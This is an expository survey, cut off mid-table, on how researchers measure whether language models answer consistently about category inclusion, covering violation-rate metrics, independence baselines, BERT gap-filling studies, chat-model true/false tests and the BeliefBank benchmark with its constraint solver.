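# Testing whether language models answer consistently about category inclusion

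## What category inclusion demands of a set of answers

One category includes another when every member of the second is also a member of the first. Dogs include spaniels, for example, and mammals include dogs. Linguists call the word for the broader category a hypernym and the word for the narrower one a hyponym, so "dog" is a hypernym of "spaniel" and a hyponym of "mammal". Much ordinary inference depends on category inclusion. Someone who hears that a neighbour has bought a spaniel can infer that the animal is a dog, breathes air and is not a fish.

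Researchers have tested for several years whether language models' answers about categories are consistent with one another. A typical test asks a model whether every spaniel is a dog, whether every dog is a mammal, and whether every spaniel is a mammal. If the model answers yes, yes and no, a reader can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing what a spaniel is.

### Inclusion as an ordering

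Inclusion orders categories roughly as "less than" orders numbers, except that in many pairs, such as dogs and fish, neither category includes the other. *Hypernym Detection Using Strict Partial Order Networks* (Dash, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2019) sets out two versions of this ordering for the "is a" relation.

- A *partial order* lets a category fall under itself. It is reflexive (every dog is a dog), antisymmetric (if each of two categories falls under the other, they are the same category) and transitive (if A falls under B and B under C, then A falls under C).
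- A *strict partial order* holds only between a narrower category and a genuinely broader one. It is irreflexive (no category is narrower than itself), asymmetric (if A is narrower than B, B is not narrower than A) and transitive.

Dash and colleagues prefer the strict version for taxonomies, arguing that "a person is a person" adds no information. The choice affects which answers a test can count as contradictory. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is every dog a mammal?" and "Is every mammal a dog?" Under the version that allows equality, these answers imply that dogs and mammals are the same category, which is false but not contradictory. They become contradictory only if the tester adds that dogs are a strictly narrower category than mammals.

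Disjointness is a separate relation that holds between two categories when they share no members. Anything that falls under one is therefore outside the other. The relation works in both directions, so if no mammal is a fish, no fish is a mammal.

Take the categories spaniels, dogs, mammals and fish, and assume that each has at least one member. Suppose a model accepts that spaniels are strictly narrower than dogs, that dogs are strictly narrower than mammals, and that no mammal is a fish. These three commitments settle all twelve questions of the form "Is every X a Y?" in which X and Y are different categories.

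| Is every... | a spaniel? | a dog? | a mammal? | a fish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaniel | | yes (accepted) | yes (transitivity) | no (disjointness) |
| dog | no (asymmetry) | | yes (accepted) | no (disjointness) |
| mammal | no (transitivity, then asymmetry) | no (asymmetry) | | no (accepted) |
| fish | no (disjointness) | no (disjointness) | no (accepted) | |

Four of the twelve cells restate what the model accepted at the start. The answers in the other eight follow from those four, and only one of the eight is "yes".

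Each question can also be put in converse form. "Dogs include spaniels" is the valid converse of "spaniels are dogs" because it swaps the nouns and reverses the relation, so the two statements are true or false together. Twelve more answers therefore follow from the same three commitments. "Every dog is a spaniel" swaps the nouns but keeps the relation the same, and it is false. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) build a test on this difference in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They train a small classifier to identify the relation between two nouns from the vectors a language model computes for them. They then give it each pair in both orders, and count a success only if it identifies the right relation in one order and the reverse relation in the other.

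A "no" to an inclusion question supports fewer conclusions than a "yes". Even if neither category includes the other, the two may still overlap. Not every dog is a pet and not every pet is a dog, yet many dogs are pets. A tester who wants to use disjointness therefore has to ask about it or assume it.

### Consistency and accuracy

A model is consistent when its answers agree with one another, and accurate when they agree with some reference. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, distinguish incorrect predictions, which conflict with a known truth, from inconsistent predictions, which break a known rule.

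Consistency and accuracy can differ widely on the twelve questions. A model that swaps mammals and fish would answer that every dog is a fish, that no fish is a mammal, and therefore that every spaniel is a fish and no spaniel is a mammal. Its twelve answers don't contradict one another, but four are false, so it is fully consistent and 67% accurate. A second model that gets eleven answers right and denies only that every spaniel is a mammal is 92% accurate but contradicts itself. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example of consistent but false answers, in which a model places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

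Perfect accuracy guarantees consistency if the reference answers are themselves consistent, but imperfect accuracy guarantees much less. Li, Gupta and colleagues tested a model that scored about 90% on a standard test of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave it unlabelled triples of sentences and selected those where the model judged that the first sentence entailed the second and the second contradicted the third. In these triples the first sentence must also contradict the third, but the model failed to find that contradiction in about 46% of them.

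That experiment needed no answer key, which is a practical advantage of testing for consistency. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, use metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering in which the tester checks a necessary relation among several outputs without checking whether any one of them is true. They drew triples of words at random, ran them through a multilingual classifier of word relations, and kept the triples where it classified the first word's link to the second, and the second's to the third, as hypernymy. The classifier rejected the link from the first word to the third, which follows from the other two, in 61% of the Chinese triples, 72% of the English ones and 74% of the Italian ones. A later calculation makes these figures less startling than they first appear.

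Measuring accuracy does require an answer key, and for categories that is usually WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Miller (1995) explains in *WordNet* that the database groups words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept, and links the sets by relations such as hyponymy. For example, a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) say the criterion for a hyponymy link is that native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". They describe the relation as transitive and asymmetrical and try to avoid entries in which a term is its own hyponym, so WordNet follows the strict version of the ordering. The valid converse is also built in, because lexicographers enter only the upward link, from tree to plant,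 and a program adds the downward one. A community-run successor, Open English Wordnet, released an edition on 31 December 2025.

An answer can disagree with WordNet without being wrong about the world. WordNet places "cat" above both "house cat" and "big cat", although, as Miller and colleagues concede, most people think first of the pet when they hear the word. A model that uses the everyday sense will lose marks. Labels from WordNet's upper levels can also overlap in meaning. For this reason, Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, left out some WordNet-based picture questions. One showed a desktop computer and offered "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", but only "machine" counted as correct.

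### Models and ways of reading their answers

Two kinds of language model appear in most of the tests. An autoregressive model, such as one of the GPT models, learns to predict the next word from the words before it. A masked model learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which many of the older studies use. The difference affects how a tester can phrase the question. An autoregressive model can answer "Is every spaniel a dog?", while a masked model more naturally takes "A spaniel is a ___" and ranks words for the gap.

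Testers can also add information to a model through fine-tuning, which trains it further and changes its weights, or in context, by putting the information in the prompt without changing the weights. Li, Zheng and Ling did both with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text. The model had to name an organism at every level from kingdom to species.

Fine-tuning the model only on plants raised the share of plant pictures it got right at every level from 18% to 37%. Fine-tuning it to list the whole hierarchy before answering raised that share to 57.5%, but the share for animal pictures fell from 20% to 4% because the model had learned to begin every list with "Plantae". For plant pictures whose species a fine-tuned version had identified unaided, naming the species in the prompt raised the share of fully correct hierarchies from 79% to 99.5%.

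The form of the information in the prompt also matters. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the coordinates of some fictional places, it made no errors about which places lay east or north of others. When the prompt gave only each place's position relative to the previous one, about 73% of the model's answers were wrong.

A tester must also decide what counts as the model's answer. The tester can let the model write freely and then look for a yes or a no in the text. This tests the output a user would see and lets the model reason from spaniel to dog to mammal before answering. However, it also produces replies such as "usually", which someone has to classify.

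The alternative is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If "yes" gets 0.30, "no" gets 0.10 and other continuations get the rest, the tester records a yes, with 75% of the probability on the two words. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) uses only these two words, pooling variants with different capitals and spacing. This method always yields an answer, even when the model would have said something else if left to write freely. The two methods can give different answers to the same question, so a consistency score depends on both the model and how its answers are read.

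### The conditional violation rate

A rule such as transitivity has a condition (both premises hold) and a conclusion. Li, Gupta and colleagues introduced the measure that many later studies use, the conditional violation rate:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of rules whose condition the model accepts but whose conclusion it rejects}}{\text{number of rules whose condition the model accepts}}$$

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 triples. The model accepts both premises in 40 of them and rejects the conclusion in 6 of those 40, so $\tau = 6/40 = 0.15$. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reports the complement, $1-\tau$, as consistency, which here would be 0.85.

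Dividing by all 200 triples instead gives a global rate of 0.03. Li, Gupta and colleagues also define this rate, but they note that a model can lower it by accepting fewer premises. A model that answers no to everything would have a global rate of zero, while its conditional rate would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

The conditional rate for transitivity also fails to detect a model that answers yes to everything. Such a model accepts every premise and every conclusion, so its violation rate is zero, and on a test made up only of true inclusions it is 100% accurate. Rules that require a no as their conclusion do detect it. The model accepts that every spaniel is a dog and that every dog is a spaniel, which violates asymmetry. It also accepts that dogs are mammals and that they are fish, which violates disjointness. It breaks both rules every time they apply, and its accuracy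 on the twelve questions in the table is 25%.

A model that answers yes to all twelve questions violates asymmetry only if inclusion is strict. If the ordering allows equality, its answers are consistent with spaniels, dogs, mammals and fish being the same thing, and only disjointness rules that out. Even a much weaker bias towards yes lowers the violation rate for transitivity without any grasp of categories. A low rate is therefore little evidence that a model understands categories until its answers to questions where the right answer is no have also been checked.

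### How consistent unlinked answers would be

Even a model with no leaning towards yes can look consistent for a dull reason. Suppose a model affirms true inclusions 90% of the time, and whether it affirms one has no bearing on whether it affirms another. It might have memorised nine tenths of a long list. It accepts both premises in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of triples. In $0.81 \times 0.1 = 8.1\%$ of all triples it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. The conditional violation rate is therefore

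$$\tau = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9 \times (1-0.9)}{0.9 \times 0.9} = 1 - 0.9 = 0.10.$$

A model violates transitivity when it accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. If its answers are independent of each other, it does this in exactly the same share of cases as it rejects true conclusions in general, however accurate it is on the premises. A model that is 90% accurate on true conclusions will therefore be 90% consistent even though nothing connects its answers, and reporting its consistency adds nothing to reporting its accuracy. Only consistency above 90% is evidence that its answers are connected.

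Detecting such a difference takes a fair number of triples. In the example with 40 accepted pairs of premises, unlinked answers at 90% would produce 4 violations on average, and 6 or more about one time in five. The observed 6 violations, a rate of 0.15, are therefore not evidence that the model does worse than a memorised list. Zero violations would be stronger evidence of a difference, since unlinked answers would produce that result only about 1.5% of the time.

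A subtler problem is that some chains are easier than others. Suppose half the chains concern familiar animals, for which the model affirms 99% of true inclusions, and half concern obscure ones, for which it affirms 81%. The average is still 90%, but the triples whose premises the model accepts come disproportionately from the familiar half, so the violation rate drops to about 8%. This is below the simple baseline, even though the answers within each half are independent. A better test would compare the model's answers to conclusions whose premises it accepts with its answers to equally familiar conclusions whose premises it rejects. Better still, the tester would change a premise and check whether the model's answer to the conclusion changes.

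*Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 had retrieved both shorter links in a chain, it also retrieved the longer one 83% of the time. The figure was 88% for GPT-3.5, 79% for BERT and 47% for T5, an older Google model. We can't take the 83% as a sign of transitive reasoning without knowing how often GPT-4 retrieves such longer links when it has missed one of the shorter ones.

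The correction can also make a model look better. Manino and colleagues drew their triples from randomly chosen words, most of them unrelated. If their classifier affirmed hypernymy for, say, 10% of random pairs, independent answers would break transitivity 90% of the time. The lower rate observed for English, 72%, would then be evidence that the answers are linked.

The published numbers for one result give a rough baseline for inconsistency. Contradiction between sentences, like disjointness between categories, holds in both directions or in neither. Li, Gupta and colleagues found that a BERT model broke this symmetry in 18.6% of sentence pairs, which was 60% of the pairs where it found a contradiction in at least one order. It therefore found a contradiction in at least one order for about 31% of pairs and in both orders for about 12%, so roughly 21.5% of all its answers were "contradiction".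 If its two answers for each pair were independent, they would disagree in about 88% of the pairs where either was "contradiction". The observed 60% is poor, but well below 88%. Some of the gap may come from pairs whose sentences contradict each other so plainly that the model gets both orders right separately.

As a baseline, Cao and colleagues train their classifier a second time, on random vectors in place of the language model's own. They subtract the baseline score to remove success due only to some relations being more common than others. When they test transitivity, they also keep every indirect pair, such as robin with animal, out of the training data. Otherwise the classifier would already have seen the answer it is supposed to infer from robin with bird and bird with animal.

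### Scores for a whole chain

Some studies ask about a category chain at every level and give credit only for a clean sweep. Wu, Ho and Vasconcelos (2023), in *ProTeCt*, defined such a score for image classifiers under the name hierarchical consistent accuracy; later work also calls it hierarchical consistency. For $N$ items, where item $i$ has a most specific category and $k_i$ broader ones above it,

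$$HC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i0} \prod_{j=1}^{k_i} c_{ij},$$

where $c_{i0}$ is 1 if the model is right about the most specific category and 0 if not, and $c_{ij}$ does the same for the $j$-th broader one. A single zero anywhere in the chain makes the whole product zero. The score can therefore never exceed accuracy at the most specific level.

Despite its name, this measures accuracy, because it compares every answer with the reference. The model that classifies dogs as fish scores zero on the spaniel chain, even though its answers are coherent.

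Because the score is a product across levels, it falls fast. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, chose the right specific label for 68% of the images Wu and colleagues gave it, but was right at every level for only 3.3%. It could recognise a tiger and then choose "person" when offered "person", "animal" and "insect". Moderate error rates are enough to produce this drop. If each image had ten broader levels and CLIP was right at each of them independently 74% of the time, it would be right at every level for about the same share of images.

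More questions per level make the test harder to pass. In the benchmark TaxonomiGQA, Qin and colleagues count a level as right only if the model correctly answers one question about the true category and four about false ones, so a model that always says yes fails. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it passes one level with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ and a chain of four levels with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Its expected hierarchical consistency on such chains is therefore about 36%.

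The same 95% accuracy per question can yield a score of up to 95% if the model gets every question wrong in a few chains and none wrong in the rest. The score falls to zero if the errors are spread so that every chain contains one. The useful measure is again how far the score is from what independent errors would produce.

Dividing the score by accuracy at the most specific level gives the share of items correctly identified at that level that the model also gets right at every broader level. Li, Zheng and Ling's figures give GPT-4o a share of 94% on a set of bird pictures (a score of 82% and an accuracy of 87%) but only 56% on plants (a score of 36% and an accuracy of 63%).

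### Counting the answers to change

A violation rate counts broken rules, and one wrong answer can break many of them. Suppose a model correctly accepts that thirty species are mammals and correctly denies that they are fish, but also affirms that every mammal is a fish. All thirty triples with that premise violate transitivity, a violation rate of 100%, but changing that one answer out of sixty-one would remove all the violations.

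Edit-based scores measure inconsistency directly, as the smallest share of answers that someone would have to change to make them all agree. Lin and colleagues develop one for relations such as "earlier than" and "east of". They draw each answer as an arrow from one item to another. Arrows that lead from A to B to C and back to A form a contradiction, so they look for the fewest arrows whose removal leaves no such loop. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method is both exact and fast on every large case. They therefore rank the items by how many arrows point at them and count the arrows that run against the ranking, which gives an upper bound on the number of changes. If the tester also supplies facts that settle every answer, the score becomes the ordinary error rate.

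The same idea applies to inclusion, but counting loops is not enough. One of two different dates must be earlier, so a model that puts A before B and B before C but denies that A came before C has in effect put C before A, which creates a loop. With inclusion, a model can accept that every spaniel is a dog and every dog is a mammal, yet deny that every spaniel is a mammal. This breaks transitivity without creating a loop, because the denial does not imply that every mammal is a spaniel. A score for inclusion therefore has to count missing arrows as well as surplus ones. A single change still repairs the answers, either accepting the conclusion or giving up one of the two premises. An edit-based score treats these three repairs alike, so it does not identify which answer is wrong.

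## Asking models directly whether one category falls under another

The most direct way to test category inclusion is to ask a model about one pair of categories at a time. A tester can leave a gap for the model to fill ("A robin is a ___") or ask a yes/no question ("Is a robin a bird?"). The early studies used gaps because BERT learned to fill gaps in training.

### What BERT puts in the gap

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reviews three early studies of BERT before reporting new tests. In the first study, Ettinger (2020) gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and checked whether its top-ranked word was the expected hypernym. The base and large versions both ranked that word first about 40% of the time and in the top five every time. The test used only 18 nouns, so each one accounts for more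 than five percentage points.

Ravichander and colleagues (2020) tested BERT on 576 nouns, each with a single meaning, first in the singular and then in the plural. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 44%, so for at least 24% of the nouns, BERT produced the hypernym for the singular but not for the plural. For example, it could complete "A car is a ___" with "vehicle" but "Cars are ___" with "trees". Ravichander and colleagues concluded that BERT's knowledge of hypernyms is not robust. Grammar may explain some of the drop, though not wrong nouns such as "trees". "A car is a ___" needs a noun in the gap, while "Cars are ___" can also take an adjective such as "expensive".

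Hanna and Mareček (2021) varied the wording instead, with sentences such as "A robin is a type of ___". They took 863 nouns from lists people had written when asked to name members of a category. BERT's best accuracy was 48%. They also tried adding an example sentence to show which meaning of a noun they intended, but accuracy fell by about five points. Their scoring penalized ambiguous nouns. "Orange" appeared once with "fruit" as the right answer and once with "color", but only BERT's top answer counted, so it could get at most one of the two right.

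Even the article before the gap changes the answers. For "A hammer is a ___", BERT-large's first five words were "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device". With "an" instead, they were "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive". Ravichander and colleagues always chose the article that fitted the right answer, so "A moth is an ___" revealed that the answer began with a vowel sound. The first list mixes a true hypernym ("tool") with the noun itself and a thing people hit with hammers ("nail"), so BERT seems to rank words by association as much as by inclusion.

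### Sixteen models and several right answers

Cao and colleagues tested eight masked models (versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) and eight autoregressive models from Meta's OPT family. They covered six relations: hypernymy, hyponymy, part to whole, whole to part, opposites and synonyms. For hypernymy, they put each of 687 nouns into seven wordings, making 4,809 sentences. The gap always came last so that the autoregressive models could fill it too. They ran sentences with both "a" and "an" and combined the results according to how common each article is in American English.

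They also dropped the assumption that each noun has one right answer. WordNet supplied a set of acceptable hypernyms covering every sense of the noun, up to two levels above it, and the average noun had about nine. Two scores use these sets:

- *Soundness* is the share of sentences in which the model's first word is in the set.
- *Completeness* is the share of the set that the model finds when it gets as many guesses as the set has words. If "robin" had nine acceptable hypernyms and two of them were among the model's first nine words, its completeness on that sentence would be 2/9, or 0.22.

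A revised version of the study keeps BERT and RoBERTa and replaces the other families with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3. The Llama models did best on hypernymy, but the best soundness for relations other than opposites was typically around 0.30, and completeness stayed below 0.25. People who filled the same gaps had soundness scores between 0.54 and 0.75 on those relations.

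A soundness of 0.30 is surprisingly low compared with the 68% that Ravichander and colleagues found for BERT, a much smaller model than Llama-3, under stricter scoring. Their nouns were unambiguous and their articles were helpful, which must account for some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the wording. The seven sentences for hypernymy include "A robin is a kind of ___", "A robin is a subordinate type of ___" and "The word robin has a more specific meaning than the word ___". Few people write sentences like the last two, and the score averages over all seven.

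Cao and colleagues checked for this effect in the 16 original models, and in every one the spread of the hypernymy scores differed significantly from one wording to another. With a single wording, each noun scores either 0 or 1 for soundness, so a different spread also means a different success rate. They did not find sufficient evidence of such an effect in people. An average over wordings therefore measures both whether a model has linked "robin" with "bird" and how well it handles odd sentences, so a failure in one wording is weak evidence that the link is missing.

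The models also tended to answer with opposites when the sentence called for a different relation. Given "An answer is similar to a ___", every version of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT ranked "question" first. This kind of error is bad for inclusion, because a model that gives a word's opposite as its hypernym places one category under another that usually excludes it.

### The asymmetry score

If a bird is a hypernym of a robin, a robin is not a hypernym of a bird. To test for this, Cao and colleagues took a score that Mruthyunjaya and colleagues (2023) had devised for factual relations. For a noun, one of its hypernyms and one wording, let $f$ be 1 if the hypernym is among the model's first $k$ words for the noun, and 0 if not. Let $r$ be 1 if the noun is among the model's first $k$ words for the hypernym, and 0 if not. The score is then

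$$\alpha_k = f\,(1 - r).$$

The model gets a point if "bird" is among its top $k$ words for "A robin is a kind of ___" and "robin" is not among its top $k$ words for "A bird is a kind of ___". The final score is the average over wordings and pairs.

With $k = 5$, none of the 16 models scored above 0.40 on hypernymy or on any of the other three asymmetric relations. RoBERTa-large was the best model or among the best on all four. Larger models did only a little better. The largest OPT model (66 billion parameters) scored 0.12 higher on hypernymy than the smallest (125 million), but in three of the seven comparisons between adjacent sizes, the smaller model did significantly better.

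A model loses the point for a pair if it doesn't name the hypernym, or if it names the hypernym but also names the noun in return, so a score of 0.40 does not mean that the models reverse the relation 60% of the time. For example, a model that names the hypernym for 40% of pairs and never contradicts itself by naming the noun in return would score 0.40. So would a model that names the hypernym for 80% of pairs but contradicts itself in half of those.

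A companion score would separate them. Let $\mu_k$ be the share of pairs where each word brings up the other. Then $\mu_k + \alpha_k$ is the share where the model names the hypernym, and

$$\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k + \alpha_k}$$

is the conditional violation rate for asymmetry, which is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Cao and colleagues use $\mu_k$ only for opposites and synonyms, where bringing up each other's partner is the correct behaviour.

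Missed hypernyms are probably the main reason for the low scores. The test considers only five words for the blank in "A bird is a kind of ___", and "robin" is one of dozens of bird names that could be among them. Even a model that ignored the direction of inclusion would leave "robin" out most of the time. A high score would therefore also be only modest evidence that a model treats inclusion as one-way.

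### Transitivity without an answer key

Gap-filling is a poor test of transitivity, because a model that completes "A robin is a ___" with "bird" may only be assigning that word a higher probability than "animal". A yes/no classifier avoids this problem because it can accept both. Manino and colleagues used such a classifier to test random triples of words. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked language model, to classify whether one word is a hypernym of another and, separately, whether two words are synonyms. The test needs no answer key, so a list of just a hundred words provides 970,200 ordered triples. Their full results also cover German and synonymy.

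| Language | Violations for hypernymy | Violations for synonymy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.3% | 80.9% |
| German | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Chinese | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| Italian | 74.1% | 65.9% |

The reproduced system had reached an accuracy of at least 50% on the standard four-label test, so its inconsistency would have been hard to guess from that score. But testing with random words makes false premises likely. If the classifier wrongly accepts that a table is a kind of river and that a river is a kind of music, transitivity requires it to accept that a table is a kind of music. If it rejects that conclusion, it violates transitivity, even though the rejection is its only correct answer of the three.

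Ambiguous words cause a different problem. A Louisville Slugger is a bat, and a bat is a mammal, but it does not follow that a Louisville Slugger is a mammal, because "bat" has a different meaning in each statement. The classifier receives only the words, without context to show which meaning is intended. The problem is worse for synonymy because small differences in meaning add up along a chain. Manino and colleagues' rates also come from one small classifier trained for one task, so they are not estimates for a chat model that can consider what "bat" means before answering.

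### Yes/no questions to chat models

In *LLM-Hype*, Ji, Shen and colleagues gave twelve chat models, released between November 2022 and March 2025, statements such as "A dalmatian is a subclass of dog." The models had to reply "true" or "false" and explain why. Half the original statements came from true inclusions and half from false ones. The false ones paired two categories at the same level, reversed a true inclusion, or paired categories that the source declared disjoint.

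Ji and colleagues compared four prompts. The first gave only the statement. The second added definitions of both terms, the third instead added facts about their place in the hierarchy (such as their parents, subclasses or instances), and the fourth added the definitions and the facts. They drew 40 statements from each of five subjects. The statements about animals and people came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and those about food, science and the environment came from a 2016 competition on building taxonomies.

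In a first round, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and GPT-4 made almost no errors on the animals and people, and none with the fullest prompt. They did worse on the technical vocabulary of the other three subjects, such as "defoliation" and "seismic monitoring". In nearly all of those errors, the models denied a true inclusion. A model that denies inclusions it does not recognise will break transitivity whenever it accepts two familiar inclusions but does not recognise the one that follows from them.

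Definitions helped most overall. Structural facts often did not help, though GLM-4 was an exception. On the environmental terms, it made 12 errors in 40 with the bare statement, but 6 and 8 with the two prompts that included structural facts. The benefit of definitions is less informative than it sounds, because a definition usually names a broader category. Someone who reads that a dalmatian is a spotted breed of dog can answer that a dalmatian is a dog without already knowing anything about dalmatians.

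For the second round, Ji and colleagues chose 40 hard statements that at least one model had got wrong. They tested all twelve models on each statement with both the least and most detailed prompts, so each model gave 80 answers.

| Model | Correct answers out of 80 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 86.25% |
| GPT-4 | 68 | 85% |
| Llama-3.3, Doubao-1.5, GLM-4, Hunyuan | 67 each | 83.75% |
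| DeepSeek-R1 | 65 | 81.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64 | 80% |
| Baichuan-4 | 63 | 78.75% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 60 | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48 | 60% |

Only three answers separate GPT-4o from the group at 83.75%, and the mix of true and false statements matters more than that gap. Of the 40 hard cases, 29 were true inclusions, so a program that always replied "true" would have scored 72.5%, well above GPT-3.5 and close to Qwen-2.5. GLM-4 leaned toward answering "true". Ten of its 13 errors were on false inclusions, which accounted for only 22 of the 80 answers. The choice of hard cases also puts the models from the first round at a disadvantage, because their mistakes helped determine which statements were hard.

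The table allows a rough comparison of models with and without step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, got one more of the 80 answers right than DeepSeek-V3, which does not do so by default. That difference is too small to be evidence either way, particularly because the statements were selected partly using R1's own errors.

The fullest prompt generally reduced errors on false inclusions, but most models made more errors on true ones. That looks more like a shift towards answering "false" than a gain in knowledge. Such a shift would also change a consistency score, because answering "false" more often lowers violations of asymmetry and disjointness but can raise violations of transitivity. Ji and colleagues measured only accuracy and left transitivity and asymmetry for later work. Their false statements include reversed inclusions, but a test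 of asymmetry needs each model's answers to the same pair in both orders.

### Asking in both orders about parts and wholes

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, used such a paired design for the related part-whole relation. For example, a wheel is part of a car, but not the reverse. They call this property antisymmetry, but they rule out the reverse in every case, so it is asymmetry as the term is used here. They did not test transitivity because it is disputed for parts. A branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, yet it sounds wrong to say that a branch is part of a forest. Category inclusion is transitive as long as the words keep their meanings.

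Proietti and Lenci took pairs from features that people had listed for common objects and from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts. Each model first answered a question such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" or judged the matching statement. If it was right, it then got the swapped version. They credited the model with knowing the relation only if it got both right, so a model that says yes to everything would get no credit.

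The models did very well on the first question, except for Llama-2-7b-chat on the statements. Scores fell sharply under the double requirement. Both Llama-2-7b and its chat version scored around chance or far below it, even though the prompt for plain Llama-2-7b included a worked example showing that a wing is part of an aeroplane but an aeroplane is not part of a wing. GPT-4 did much better, but on the ConceptNet pairs it met the requirement for only 69% of the questions and 66% of the statements. ConceptNet's parts are often rare or technical, which makes the pairs hard in either order.

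Obscure vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also failed on parts it had listed itself. It named 11,627 parts of various objects, and when Proietti and Lenci checked about 4,000 by hand, 97.5% were correct. Yet it gave the right answers in both orders for only 81% of its own parts when the test used questions, and 75% when it used statements. At least 6% of the pairs therefore went from pass to fail when only the phrasing changed. Naming a part and judging a claim about it seem to be partly separate skills in this model, which is a reason not to treat gap-filling and yes/no scores for hypernymy as measures of the same thing.

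For the two Llama models, Proietti and Lenci also compared the probability of each correct sentence with that of its swapped version. Both models gave the correct sentence the higher probability about 75% of the time. They did worse on the yes/no questions, but that test is harder to pass by chance, since random guessing gets two questions right together only 25% of the time and picks the correct sentence from a pair 50% of the time. A general tendency to answer "yes" also can't affect the comparison of probabilities, because the model doesn't have to answer a question, and this alone may explain some of the improvement.

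Finally, Proietti and Lenci looked at the vectors that the Llama models store for words at their input and output. If these vectors encoded the part-whole relation as a direction, the step from "wheel" to "car" would be roughly parallel to the step from "wing" to "aircraft". They could recover such a direction only in part. The parts of particular classes of object lay close together, but no general part-whole relation emerged. The stored vectors are only the first and last stages of the computation, so the layers between them could still compute which of two things is the part.

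## Benchmarks of consistency across many beliefs

Asking about one pair of categories in both orders can only reveal a contradiction within that pair. A model's answers about poodles may also conflict with its answers about dogs, mammals, birds and tails, and finding those conflicts takes many connected questions. Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank in 2021, which supplies such questions and the rules that connect them. Several later studies reuse it.

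### How BeliefBank works

Kassner and colleagues started with 121 general concepts that occur often in ConceptNet, such as "mammal", leaving out very ambiguous words such as "bat". They turned ConceptNet's facts about each concept into rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and removed the false ones by hand, which left 1,836 rules. They also took 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories from ConceptNet and WordNet. Each pair adds two rules (if X is a dog, X is not a bird, and if X is a bird, X is not a dog), for a total of 2,612.

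Kassner and colleagues then replaced X with each of 85 animals and plants. For each one, they labelled by hand only the sentences that no other sentence implied, and used the rules to label the rest. For example, once a person labels "a poodle is a dog" true, the rules label "a poodle has a tail" true and "a poodle is a bird" false. This produced 12,525 labelled sentences. They call the labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions.

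They tested Macaw, a question-answering model based on Google's T5, on yes-or-no questions. Its consistency was 72.5%, so it rejected the conclusions of 27.5% of the rules whose conditions it accepted. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of its yes answers were right; for example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Its accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 69.3%.

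A rough calculation suggests that Macaw's 72.5% consistency is not evidence for or against links between its answers. Suppose one sentence in ten is true. Based on Macaw's figures, it then accepts about 9% of the false sentences. If its answers were independent of each other, it would break an implication about 2% of the time when the conclusion was true and 91% of the time when it was false. A true condition leads to a true conclusion, but 46% of the conditions Macaw accepts may be false, and a false condition can lead to a true or a false conclusion. Independent answers would therefore break between 2% and 43% of the implications, depending on how many of the false conditions had false conclusions. The equivalent range for exclusions is 9% to 50%. Macaw's 27.5% lies inside both ranges.

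### Flipping the cheapest answers

Kassner and colleagues left Macaw unchanged but stored its answers and added two ways of improving them. One is a weighted satisfiability solver, a program that searches for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Overruling one of Macaw's answers adds a penalty that depends on Macaw's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight.

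Suppose Macaw labels "a poodle is a dog" as true with confidence 0.9 and "a poodle is a bird" as true with confidence 0.6, and every rule has a weight of 1.0. Keeping both answers breaks two exclusion rules, for a penalty of 2.0. Changing the dog answer to false carries a penalty of 0.9, and changing the bird answer to false carries a penalty of only 0.6, so the solver correctly changes the bird answer.

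Now suppose Macaw also denies, with confidence 0.5, that a poodle has a tail. That answer conflicts with the rule that dogs have tails. These are four of the eight possible outcomes:

| Dog? | Bird? | Tail? | Cost of overruled answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| yes | no | yes | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
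| no | yes | no | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

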